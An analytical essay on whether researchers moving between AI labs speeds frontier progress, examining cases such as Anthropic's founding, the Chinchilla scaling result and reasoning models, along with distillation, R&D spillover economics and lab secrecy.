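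OpenAI (2020) announced at the end of that year that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving to start a new project with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues". Amodei had helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3. The project became Anthropic, and when Anthropic (2021) announced $124 million of funding in May 2021, it listed GPT-3 and scaling laws among its team's earlier work. Around 12 other former OpenAI researchers had joined by June, according to Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021). By December, Anthropic's researchers included Tom Brown, who led OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan, who led its scaling laws paper.

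Anyone could read those papers, but they left a lot out. According to Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, OpenAI did not release or explain the software it had used to train GPT-3, so outsiders had to write their own. Anthropic's founders also took with them a belief that adding compute would keep improving the models. Amodei said in Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) that they had believed this more strongly than most people at OpenAI.

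About a year after Amodei left OpenAI, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) described Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, each trained on 400 billion tokens. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so the largest model took about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, roughly 40% of GPT-3's total.

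The founders' experience probably explains much of that speed. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, also by Cottier, estimates that a team needed at least two years of combined experience with models of billions of parameters to build something like GPT-3. Anthropic started with that experience, while most new companies would have had to hire people who had it from one of a few labs.

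OpenAI still had its methods and later trained GPT-4 without the people who had left, so the know-how was in two places, as the diffusion view predicts. But OpenAI lost the work those people would have done, and there is no way to know how much sooner GPT-4 would have appeared if they had stayed.

### How DeepMind and Meta followed GPT-3

DeepMind finished training Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Geoffrey Irving's move from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019 may have helped. He told Cottier that colleagues at DeepMind began scaling up language models soon after he arrived. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 also in October 2019, so someone leaving OpenAI then could have known about it long before the public did. But nothing shows that Irving passed on any secrets.

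Irving also said that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push" at DeepMind. It wasn't clear whether he meant inside knowledge, the paper or the publicity that followed. Cottier guessed that GPT-3 sped up similar work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a range of one to eighteen. According to Rethink Priorities, both already had the engineers, data and chips they needed. They had been slower to see how useful such a large model would be, and a published result could show them that without anyone changing jobs.

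Meta released OPT-175B, an explicit attempt to copy GPT-3, in May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. Most of that time passed before the project began, so the delay does not show that Meta struggled without OpenAI's staff. The project took only about 78 days, including 33 days of training, and Meta then spent four months preparing to publish. By the time the project started, newer chips had made training much cheaper, and Meta could use Megatron-LM, Nvidia's free software for training large models. Rethink Priorities estimates that the final training run cost about $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for GPT-3.

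### Who knew the Chinchilla scaling laws first?

A lab with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little data or a smaller model on more. Under OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws, a lab with ten times as much compute should make its model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, March 2022) reported that this approach wasted compute. It found that model size and data should grow at the same rate, so ten times the compute should make each about 3.2 times larger.

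The researchers trained more than 400 models to reach this result. In one set of experiments, they chose nine compute budgets and trained models of several sizes with each. Models that were too small couldn't learn enough, and those too large saw too little data, so each budget had a best size in between. Two other methods gave similar answers.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of OpenAI's error to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it over the course of a run. OpenAI had used the same schedule for every model and estimated the results of shorter runs from measurements taken partway through longer ones, before the learning rate had finished falling. This made short runs look worse than they were and distorted the estimate of how much data a larger model needs.

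To test the new rule, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, more than seven percentage points above Gopher. It also took less compute to run. Rethink Priorities estimates that the rule cut the compute needed to match GPT-3 by about two thirds.

Buck and Anders claim in *How useful is the information you get* that people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew this, but they give no dates and don't explain how the two companies learned it. The models that labs trained before the paper provide a rough check on the claim.

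| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Largest model in Anthropic's December 2021 paper | 52 billion | 400 billion | 7.7 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

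Anthropic trained its model on far more tokens per parameter than the others before Chinchilla, but well under the 20 that became the rule of thumb. The higher ratio may also be a coincidence, because Anthropic used 400 billion tokens for every model in the series, even one with 13 million parameters, rather than adjusting the data to each model's size. The table therefore doesn't show that Anthropic knew the rule in 2021.

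Job moves could explain how both companies knew about the error. If OpenAI found it before the end of 2020, Anthropic's founders could have taken the correction with them. But Kaplan, who had led the original work, was at Anthropic and well placed to find the error independently. Someone at DeepMind could also have mentioned the result to a friend before publication. There is no public evidence that makes one of these explanations more likely than the others.

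The paper gave competing labs a rule they could apply without hiring anyone. The rule had been public for three years when Meta hired Jack Rae, one of the paper's authors, in 2025. By then, labs had also found reasons to depart from it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the rule gives the lowest training error for a fixed training budget, but many developers now train small models on far more data than the rule recommends because small models are cheaper to run.

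### How did reasoning models spread?

OpenAI had an early version of its reasoning work, known as Q*, by November 2023, and released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. OpenAI was secretive about the method at first. Buck and Anders have heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed at the time that other companies already knew how to do it.

Researchers could change labs during those ten months, yet no rival released a reasoning model before o1. This suggests that departing staff did not spread the method quickly, although a lab that learned of it in mid-2024 might still have been developing its own version in September.

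Several labs then followed within months, some using several times less training compute, according to Epoch AI. In a footnote, Epoch also repeats a rumor that Anthropic reproduced the idea within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, though reproducing the idea is much easier than finishing a product. If the rumor is true, Anthropic probably already had a suitable model and most of the necessary software. It probably didn't get the idea by hiring someone after the announcement, because two weeks is hardly enough time to recruit a researcher and use their knowledge. If a former OpenAI employee had described the method months earlier and Anthropic had believed it would work, Anthropic would probably have started sooner.

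In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek published the method behind its reasoning model, R1, and let anyone download the model. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of its very rough guess for o1. From then on, a lab could learn the main steps from DeepSeek's paper without hiring from OpenAI.

Publication didn't help every lab equally, though. Meta still had no reasoning model that June, when it hired Trapit Bansal, a reasoning specialist from OpenAI. Bansal may have helped Meta avoid mistakes that the paper didn't cover. But several other labs had already copied the method by then, so even if hiring him was decisive for Meta, job moves weren't necessary for the method to spread.

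### How academics nearly matched AlphaFold 2

DeepMind showed in late 2020 that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins far better than earlier systems, but it did not publish the full method until July 15, 2021. On the same day, a team of academics published RoseTTAFold, which came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2. They had developed it in about seven months without the full method.

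DeepMind had already outlined how AlphaFold 2 worked. The academics knew that it compared a protein with related ones and predicted the protein's shape directly from those comparisons. They also knew that it used attention, the central mechanism of the Transformer, and that the part of the network that predicted the shape worked however the protein was rotated. They did not know the exact design or how DeepMind had trained it.

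On one measure of accuracy from the 2020 competition, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%, according to numbers Epoch AI read off a chart. Epoch AI also estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute, which might explain some of the gap. The missing details probably explain some of it too.

The academics did much better than Collins's laser builders, who could not build a working laser from written sources alone. One likely reason is that protein researchers could quickly tell whether a change to their software had helped by testing it against known structures. Someone whose laser didn't work had much less information about what was wrong.

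### Why does it help to know that something works?

Epoch AI compares a rival's success to the first mile run in under four minutes, which showed other runners that it was possible. Likewise, an AI lab that sees a rival succeed can put more people and chips into an approach it might otherwise have treated as a gamble.

Suppose a lab has many promising ideas, each with a 10% chance of working, and needs $20 million to test each one. It will spend an average of $200 million for each success. If a rival shows that one of these ideas works, the lab may have an 80% chance of getting it to work too. The average cost of a success then falls to $25 million, even though the rival hasn't explained its method.

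A rival's success also changes how a lab interprets its own failures. Before o1, a lab whose first attempt at a reasoning model disappointed could reasonably have concluded that the idea was bad. After o1, it had more reason to look for a mistake in its own work and try again.

An announcement helps rivals only if it reveals which idea worked. Anyone could see that o1 reasoned at length before answering and that AlphaFold 2 predicted protein shapes accurately. But someone using a chatbot can't tell how many tokens its developer trained it on, so rivals can't copy an improvement like Chinchilla's just by seeing the finished model. They have to find it themselves or learn it from a paper, a conversation or a recruit. Job moves should matter most for these hidden improvements.

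### Could rivals learn from the model instead of its makers?

Trailing labs may also keep up through distillation, by training on a rival model's answers without hiring the rival's staff. Labs often distill their own models too. Google, for example, uses its large Gemini models to produce the faster, cheaper Flash series.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all accused Chinese companies of distilling their models without permission. Anthropic, which has given the most detail, says that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used more than 24,000 accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Helen Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) said there is strong evidence that Chinese companies use distillation.

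A lab can benefit from distillation without an enormous amount of data. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models using about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. A 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition test, compared with R1's 79.8%. A 1.5-billion-parameter version scored only 28.9%, so small models keep much less of the original's ability. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected around 100 billion tokens from Claude. Epoch AI also thinks distillation can cut the compute a follower needs severalfold, though it considers the evidence patchy.

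Toner told the senators that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese labs could follow American ones so quickly. It lets a developer shorten some stages of training, but the developer must still build and train a working model. Labs also need their own reinforcement learning to produce strong reasoning models, according to Nathan Lambert, whom Epoch AI cites. Toner gave at least as much weight to other factors, both legitimate and illegitimate, and stressed that Chinese researchers produce real innovations.

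The other channels she named include hacking, theft by insiders and job moves. She said that what she called algorithmic secrets often fit into a sentence or two and frequently pass between companies "inside the heads of researchers". The Chinchilla rule would have been a good example before March 2022, since someone could have passed it on by saying "use about 20 tokens per parameter".

But Toner didn't name a secret that had spread this way. She described three thefts: a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, Linwei Ding copied confidential files at Google, and someone breached Mercor, a company that supplies training data. She may know of other cases from her time on OpenAI's board that she couldn't discuss. Conversations also leave little evidence, so the lack of public examples is a poor guide to how often recruits pass on secrets.

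Distillation makes it harder to tell whether hiring caused a trailing lab to improve. Moonshot AI nearly matched the American leaders in 2026 without a known wave of recruits from them, and it is one of the companies Anthropic accused of distillation. A lab that both hires from a rival and trains on the rival's model's answers could improve for either reason. But distillation can't explain the founding of Anthropic or the Chinchilla result, because neither depended on copying a stronger model's answers.

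### How often were job moves decisive?

Job moves were clearly decisive in one of the four cases, the founding of Anthropic. Even there, OpenAI had already published the central ideas, and the founders mainly brought the experience needed to carry them out. Moves may have spread the Chinchilla result to one or two labs, but nobody has shown that they did. For reasoning models and AlphaFold 2, rivals could make rapid progress once they had seen the results, and published methods later supplied many of the details.

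Hiring could matter much more for everyday know-how than for famous breakthroughs, so one in four isn't an estimate of how often it matters in general. These cases are famous because companies announced the results, which also made them easier to copy. If a recruit tells a new lab how to avoid a common training failure, the lab may save months and never mention it.

To measure the effect of hiring, researchers would need records of when the first lab found each method, when another lab began testing it, and when any public hint of it appeared. They would also need to know who joined each lab, when, and which team each recruit had worked on before. Public lists of job moves usually give the employers and dates but not the methods the recruits knew.

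Researchers could use those records to compare labs that hired people who had worked on a method with similar labs that hired from other teams at the same company. Suppose four labs recruit from OpenAI before it announces a new training method. Two hire people who worked on the method, and two hire product engineers. If the first two labs adopt the method six months before the others, their recruits may have brought it. But those labs might have hired specialists because they had already decided to work on the problem.

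Garden leave could help show whether a lab adopted a method because of a recruit or was already planning to. Suppose two labs each hire a DeepMind specialist in January, but one can start in February and the other only in August. If the labs adopt the specialists' method about six months apart, the recruits probably brought it. If both adopt it in March, they probably learned it some other way, since one specialist would still be on leave. The comparison would need recruits of similar seniority, because DeepMind reportedly imposes longer waits on some senior staff.

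The labs hold much of this information in their experiment logs and code histories, which record when someone first tried a method. The labs have little reason to publish records that could help competitors or support a trade secret lawsuit. A trusted outsider could match the records privately and publish only the average delay between a specialist's arrival and the new lab's first use of the method.

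## Does faster spreading speed the frontier or only help followers catch up?

Know-how passed between labs speeds up the frontier only if the receiving lab can use it to build a better model than any that exists. If a trailing lab learns a method that the leader already has, it catches up, but the best model arrives no sooner. Nobody outside the labs has measured how much know-how moves in each direction. A small calculation can still show what the answer depends on and roughly how large the effect could be.

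### Two labs and six training methods

The numbers in this example are invented. Two equally capable labs each find four new training methods a year. They have two methods in common, so they know six between them, but each can use only its own four.

Now suppose that researchers who change labs bring their new lab a quarter of the methods that only their old lab knew. Each lab gains half a method a year, so it uses 4.5 methods instead of 4, an increase of an eighth. Both labs are at the frontier, so the best models improve faster.

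Departures also interrupt work. Suppose they reduce the number of methods each lab finds by a tenth, from four to 3.6, and the other lab lacks 1.8 of those. If each lab learns a quarter of the methods it lacks, it gains 0.45 and uses 4.05 in total, barely more than the original four. A reduction of a ninth would cancel the gain, and a larger one would mean that poaching slows both labs down.

The general formula is n × (1 − d) × (1 + t × (1 − s)). Here n is the number of methods a lab would find undisturbed, d is the share it loses to disruption, t is the share of the other lab's exclusive methods that recruits bring, and s is the share that both labs find. Small changes in these numbers can turn a gain into a loss:

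| Methods both labs find | Share that recruits carry | Own finds lost to departures | Methods each lab uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | A quarter | None | 4.5 |
| 2 of 4 | A quarter | A tenth | 4.05 |
| 3 of 4 | A quarter | A tenth | About 3.8 |
| 1 of 4 | A quarter | A tenth | About 4.3 |
| 2 of 4 | Half | A tenth | 4.5 |

Supporters of the diffusion and reallocation views could both accept this formula and disagree only about the values to put into it. The diffusion view requires that labs discover different things and that recruits bring a lot of know-how with them. The reallocation view fits better if labs mostly find the same methods, or if departures do enough damage to cancel out what recruits contribute.

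The result changes if one lab is behind. Suppose the leader finds four methods and the follower finds two, both of which the leader also has. Recruits from the leader bring the follower a quarter of the other two, so it uses 2.5 methods instead of two. The leader still uses four, because the follower has no methods that are new to it. If losing those people also makes the leader find a tenth fewer methods, it uses 3.6. The gap then narrows partly because the frontier has slowed.

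The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because it leaves out the benefit of hearing early about a method that both labs would have found anyway. On average, each lab will be second to find one of the two shared methods. If recruits reveal a quarter of these in time, the lab saves an average of a quarter of the effort needed to find one method, which it can put into other work. Hearing about failed experiments also saves effort.

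Know-how from different labs may not combine so freely. According to work that Choo (2026) reviews in *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms*, a firm needs its own research to recognize and apply what outsiders know. A lab should therefore learn most easily from a rival working on similar problems, but that rival has probably found many of the same methods. A rival with very different methods has more to teach, but people hired from it may find that knowledge harder to apply in their new lab.

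### From methods to months

The time saved by extra methods depends on how much of AI progress comes from better methods. Suppose half does, and the rest comes from growth in compute. If methods advance an eighth faster and compute grows as before, overall progress runs at 0.5 × 1.125 + 0.5 = 1.0625 times its old speed. A milestone that was 48 months away would arrive in about 45 months.

That is nearly three months sooner, but it assumes departures do no harm. If they instead reduce each lab's discoveries by a tenth, methods advance only 1.25% faster, and the milestone arrives about nine days sooner.

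In this example, both labs reach the milestone earlier but on the same date, so neither gains a lead. A lab deciding whether to poach someone therefore has little reason to care about that shared gain.

### How much progress comes from better methods?

The assumption of one half is close to an estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). They combined results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, giving each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year on this scale, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

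Ho and colleagues used three generations of Meta's Llama models to separate the effect of methods from that of compute. Meta trained the models within each generation in much the same way but with different amounts of compute, so comparing them shows how much compute alone helps. Applying that relationship to frontier models, they estimated that capability would have risen by about 0.3 units a year even with no growth in compute, which is about 55% of the total yearly increase.

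The estimate is very uncertain, because each generation had only four models and the result for the newest generation differed considerably from those for the other two. The estimated effect of methods ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, or 18% to 91% of the frontier's progress. The central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, but the range runs from no fall to a fiftyfold fall.

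Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), researchers at MIT, reached a much lower figure in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They studied how the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, related to each model's training compute, release period and developer. They attributed 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute.

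That percentage describes how good the top models were, but the 48-month calculation depends on what made them improve. Mertens and colleagues also estimated this, by comparing Llama 2 with GPT-4.5. On their log-odds scale, extra compute would have added 2.9 points, methods shared across the field 0.7, and company-specific methods 0.3. Better methods therefore account for about a quarter of the 3.9-point total. The actual improvement was only 2.5 points, because GPT-4.5 used its compute inefficiently by OpenAI's standards.

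Their choice of Llama 2 as the starting point probably exaggerates the role of compute. GPT-4 came out earlier, in March 2023, and was a much stronger model that had used far more compute, so starting from Llama 2 makes frontier compute seem to have grown more than it did. They also left out reasoning models. When they included them, they found that progress depended less on compute, although compute still mattered most.

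In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a very different account, writing that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities over the past few years, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. Mertens and colleagues had used an outsider's estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations for GPT-4.5, at least forty times as many.

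Outsiders' estimates of compute may be a weak point in the MIT study. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said people generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If they also overestimate it for other companies' largest models, the study overstates the role of compute. Mertens and colleagues got similar results when they excluded the uncertain estimates, but this also removed many of the leading proprietary models.

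Kaplan's figures don't settle the matter either, because they cover the compute for single training runs, and a lab also spends compute on experiments and on generating training data. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Some advances need both a new method and more compute. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI got most of that improvement from reinforcement learning, which was a new way to train reasoning models but also took a lot of compute.

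Kaplan gave no percentage for the contribution of methods, but the calculation can use the other estimates. The table assumes that methods advance an eighth faster and that departures do no harm.

| Share of progress from better methods | A milestone 48 months away arrives in |
|---|---|
| 18% (low end, Ho and colleagues) | 46.9 months |
| About 25% (from Mertens and colleagues) | 46.5 months |
| 50% (the example) | 45.2 months |
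| 55% (central estimate, Ho and colleagues) | 44.9 months |
| 91% (high end, Ho and colleagues) | 43.1 months |

Even at the highest share in the table, the time saved is less than five months in four years. If departures also reduce each lab's discoveries by a tenth, the time saved is under three weeks at every share. The damage from departures therefore matters at least as much as the dispute over where progress comes from, but researchers have studied it much less.

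### Do labs need ideas or chips?

Labs need compute to find methods, so the two are not separate sources of progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the pace of software progress as proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Under this formula, doubling labor alone speeds up a lab's progress by about 46%, while doubling both labor and compute makes it twice as fast.

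This formula gives a middle position between the two views. Suppose recruits know enough about failed experiments that a lab can skip a tenth of its planned experiments. The compute it saves lets it run about 11% more useful experiments, which speeds up its progress by about 5%. Know-how therefore helps even a lab that is short of chips. But losing a tenth of its research labor would slow the same lab by slightly more, almost 6%. Because the exponents are assumptions, the formula can help compare the two effects but can't show how large either is at a real lab.

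### Can know-how make up for a tenfold gap in compute?

Followers could benefit a lot from poaching even if the frontier gains little. Progress in matching existing models is often much faster than progress at the frontier, because a follower already knows that the result is possible and can use methods developed since. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. An earlier estimate, based on data up to 2023, was a factor of three a year.

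A reader disputed the new figure in a comment on LessWrong's copy of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The reader argued that the result depends heavily on Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, which many people think used a great deal of compute to make up for poor methods. A follower can easily match an inefficient model with much less compute. The reader accepted that such savings are real but said they shouldn't be confused with progress in the best methods.

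Mertens and colleagues also found that better methods made more difference below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score fell fiftyfold, and company-specific methods contributed about as much to that fall as shared ones. Some developers used compute up to 61 times more efficiently than small companies did. A company that hires from an efficient developer might gain part of that advantage, but efficiency also varied widely among models from the same company. The recruit could have worked on one of the less efficient models, or know only part of what made a better one efficient.

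A poor lab still can't easily catch up with a rich one through know-how alone. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI. Spillovers can close such a gap only if they help poorer labs much more than richer ones, which Epoch AI doubts. Rich labs can also hire from poor ones and read everything about an open model. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying hasn't removed their need to do their own research.

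Epoch AI was asking which companies can compete, though, not how fast the frontier moves. Suppose a rich lab has 100 units of compute and a poor one has 10, and both learn a method that halves the compute a model needs. They can now do what used to take 200 and 20 units. The rich lab is still ten times ahead, so the method hasn't helped the poor lab compete, but the frontier has moved a long way. If instead only the rich lab has the method at first, the ratio is 200 to 10. When the poor lab learns it, the ratio falls to 200 to 20, but the frontier doesn't move.

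The direction in which people move therefore matters a lot. Someone who brings a new method from a small lab to a large one can speed up the frontier even though the gap between the labs grows. The method may even help the larger lab more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) concludes that algorithmic progress has helped builders of large models more than builders of smaller ones, and Epoch AI gives the Transformer as an example of a method that saves more compute at larger scales.

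### Spillovers and business stealing

A company's research can help its competitors through spillovers, but it can also hurt them by winning their customers, which economists call business stealing. When a rival does more research, a company's value may rise or fall, depending on which effect is larger.

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen separated the two effects by measuring how much companies overlap in the fields they patent in and in the kinds of product they sell. A firm that makes chips for cars and one that makes chips for phones may share a lot of technology but few customers. If research at the first firm makes the second more productive, that is a spillover. When two firms have the same customers but different technology, one firm's research can instead lower the other's value without affecting what it can invent.

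A boom in some technology could lead many firms to do more research and also raise their value, which would look like a spillover. To avoid this, *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) uses changes in federal and state tax incentives for research. A new tax credit gives some firms a reason to do more research, and that reason is unrelated to the prospects of the firms around them.

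Spillovers were much larger than business stealing, and the total return to society from a firm's research was at least twice the firm's own return. In a working paper on US firms from 1980 to 2001, Bloom and colleagues (2007) also found spillovers when they looked at three high-tech sectors separately.

Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, extended the data to 2015. They found that spillovers were about as large as in the mid-1980s, but the ratio of social to private returns had risen from three to four.

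These results are good evidence that companies gain from their competitors' research, but they cover every way that knowledge spreads, including patents, papers and suppliers. They show what happens when neighboring firms do more research, given the usual amount of leakage. Poaching changes how much knowledge leaks, and firms might respond by doing less research. Frontier labs would also be hard to study this way because OpenAI and Anthropic use similar technology and compete for many of the same customers.

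The size of the effect also fits Epoch AI's doubts about small labs. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a firm's market value grows by 2 to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. It notes that market value isn't directly comparable to compute, but an effect of that size doesn't suggest that spillovers can replace 90% of a rival's chips.

### Do labs keep too many secrets?

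If research benefits society more than the firm that pays for it, the firm may keep secret an idea that would do more good if it spread. *Innovation and Strategic Network Formation* (2023), by the economist Krishna Dasaratha, models that choice. In the model, each new product combines several ideas, and no firm discovers all of them alone. A more open firm learns more from others but also reveals more to potential competitors.

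When firms are very secretive, an idea reaches only a few others before it stops spreading, but if they are open enough, ideas pass from firm to firm and reach a large part of the industry. Dasaratha found that firms choose a level of openness right at the threshold where ideas begin to spread widely. Innovation would rise sharply if they were a little more open, but they all stay too secretive because each firm ignores the benefit its openness brings to others.

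In Dasaratha's model, several kinds of intervention to make firms share more fail because firms respond by becoming more secretive. Labs might respond to more poaching by telling each employee less. Dasaratha's solution is to add public innovators, which have no reason to keep secrets and can pass ideas between private firms.

Dasaratha's model assumes a very large number of firms, while frontier AI has a handful of leading labs that watch each other closely. The model also leaves out chip shortages, which can keep a lab from using an idea it has learned. Its main lesson for AI is that labs acting sensibly in their own interest can still be more secretive than is best for the field as a whole.

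Labs act as if leaks would help their rivals. In November 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, in redactions "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The redactions show that Anthropic thought the information could help rivals, but not how much they would have gained from it.

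Labs have recently become more open about some results, though not about how they got them. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published their pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, for models going back to 2023. Rivals can tell from these figures that something has worked, but not what it was. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that labs rarely share such data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepted that the figures would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought shared safety measures mattered more.

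### Will labs invest less if their ideas leak?

Leaks could also worsen the hold-up problem. The studies of state noncompete laws found that this problem was real but did not outweigh the benefits of mobility for patenting. In the invented example, if a lab responded to poaching by cutting research enough to lose a ninth of its finds, the loss would cancel the entire gain from what recruits brought.

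However, a lab can't rely completely on its rivals' discoveries. If Choo is right that firms need their own research to use outside knowledge, a lab that stopped experimenting would gradually lose the ability to learn from the people it hired. This gives labs a reason to keep investing in research even when some results leak. Epoch AI says research costs are the main reason AI companies are not yet profitable, so labs are still spending heavily on research despite frequent poaching, though they might spend even more without it.

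Fear of poaching may also lead a lab to keep researchers it doesn't fully use, since a company can gain by keeping them away from a competitor. Choo discusses a study of a legal change related to what firms can patent. After the change, affected firms' monthly net hiring rose by 0.31 percentage points, mostly because fewer people left. The firms may have been hoarding staff, but the change may also have made their own projects more profitable. To show that the field had lost anything, we would need to know what the researchers would have achieved elsewhere.

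### Does a closer follower make the leader go faster?

Know-how that only helps a follower catch up could still speed up the frontier if the leader responds by moving faster. A lab whose lead shrinks from a year to a month may lose customers if it takes its time over a new model. The leading labs were already close in late 2025. Ho and colleagues found the ten best models within about 0.2 units of each other, or a little over four months of progress at the usual rate. If leaders speed up when a rival gets close, much of that effect may already have happened, and a little more poaching might add little pressure.

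A follower can also overtake the leader after catching up. In November 2026 the writer nostalgebraist compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's records on the Epoch Capabilities Index in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and the company led the field for a while. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled only in late 2025, and Anthropic then caught up and took the lead.

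One explanation nostalgebraist offers is that Anthropic had begun using reinforcement learning on a large scale, as OpenAI had earlier. If so, a method that first helped a follower catch up later advanced the frontier, because the follower was already improving slightly faster and could build on that trend. That would weaken the distinction between catching up and advancing the frontier, at least for a follower with plenty of compute. It wouldn't show that poaching spread the method, since rivals could copy reasoning models from the announcement and later publications.

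The timing doesn't show that competition made either company hurry. OpenAI sped up when it found a powerful new method, which it would have wanted to use whether or not Anthropic was close behind. METR and others have attributed Anthropic's later acceleration mainly to its use of AI in research, which would have helped it even without a rival.

Competition can also discourage a leader from slowing down. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. At the time, Anthropic's best unreleased model scored 186.3 on its own version of the capabilities index, while OpenAI's best public model scored 176.4, according to 机器之心. Anthropic had no score for OpenAI's best unreleased model, so its true lead was unclear. A lab that thinks it is ahead can delay more easily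 than one that expects a rival to pass it within weeks. If poaching shortens leads, it may make these delays rarer, and the frontier would then move faster even without better methods.

### When AI systems do more of the research

Poaching may spread less know-how as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because Anthropic would also have had good reason to give its faster researchers more compute. Either estimate would mean that AI already has a considerable effect on the pace of research.

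When people run experiments, they remember what they tried and what went wrong. If AI agents run most of the experiments, more of that knowledge will be in logs, code and internal tools that a departing researcher has to leave behind. The researcher also loses access to unreleased models. Someone who left Anthropic in November 2026 could no longer use an internal model that scored about seven points higher than the best Claude model available to the public. In the example, the share of know-how that recruits carry would fall, and so would the gain from their moving between labs.

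Automation could also make a small amount of know-how more useful. A recruit might remember only that a rival had success with a certain kind of training data. A human team could need months to work out the details, but a lab with thousands of capable agents and enough compute might test many versions in days. Such a lab would only need a recruit who knew what to try. The richest labs can run the most agents, so they would benefit most, and this kind of spreading would be more likely to help the frontier than small followers.

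Departures may also do less damage if a lab's systems retain most of what its former employees knew. In the example, if recruits carry only a tenth of what the other lab lacks, the gain disappears once departures reduce each lab's finds by just under 5%, instead of 11%. Automation would therefore shrink both the gain and the loss from poaching, and it isn't clear which would shrink faster.

Some researchers already expect their knowledge to lose value, and Axios reports that they see a limited time to earn very high pay before AI systems take over more of the work. If labs agreed, they would probably offer less for a researcher's experience and spend more on compute to run their own AI researchers. But the last researchers who can judge which experiments are worth running could become more valuable for a time, because each of their decisions would direct the work of many more AI agents.
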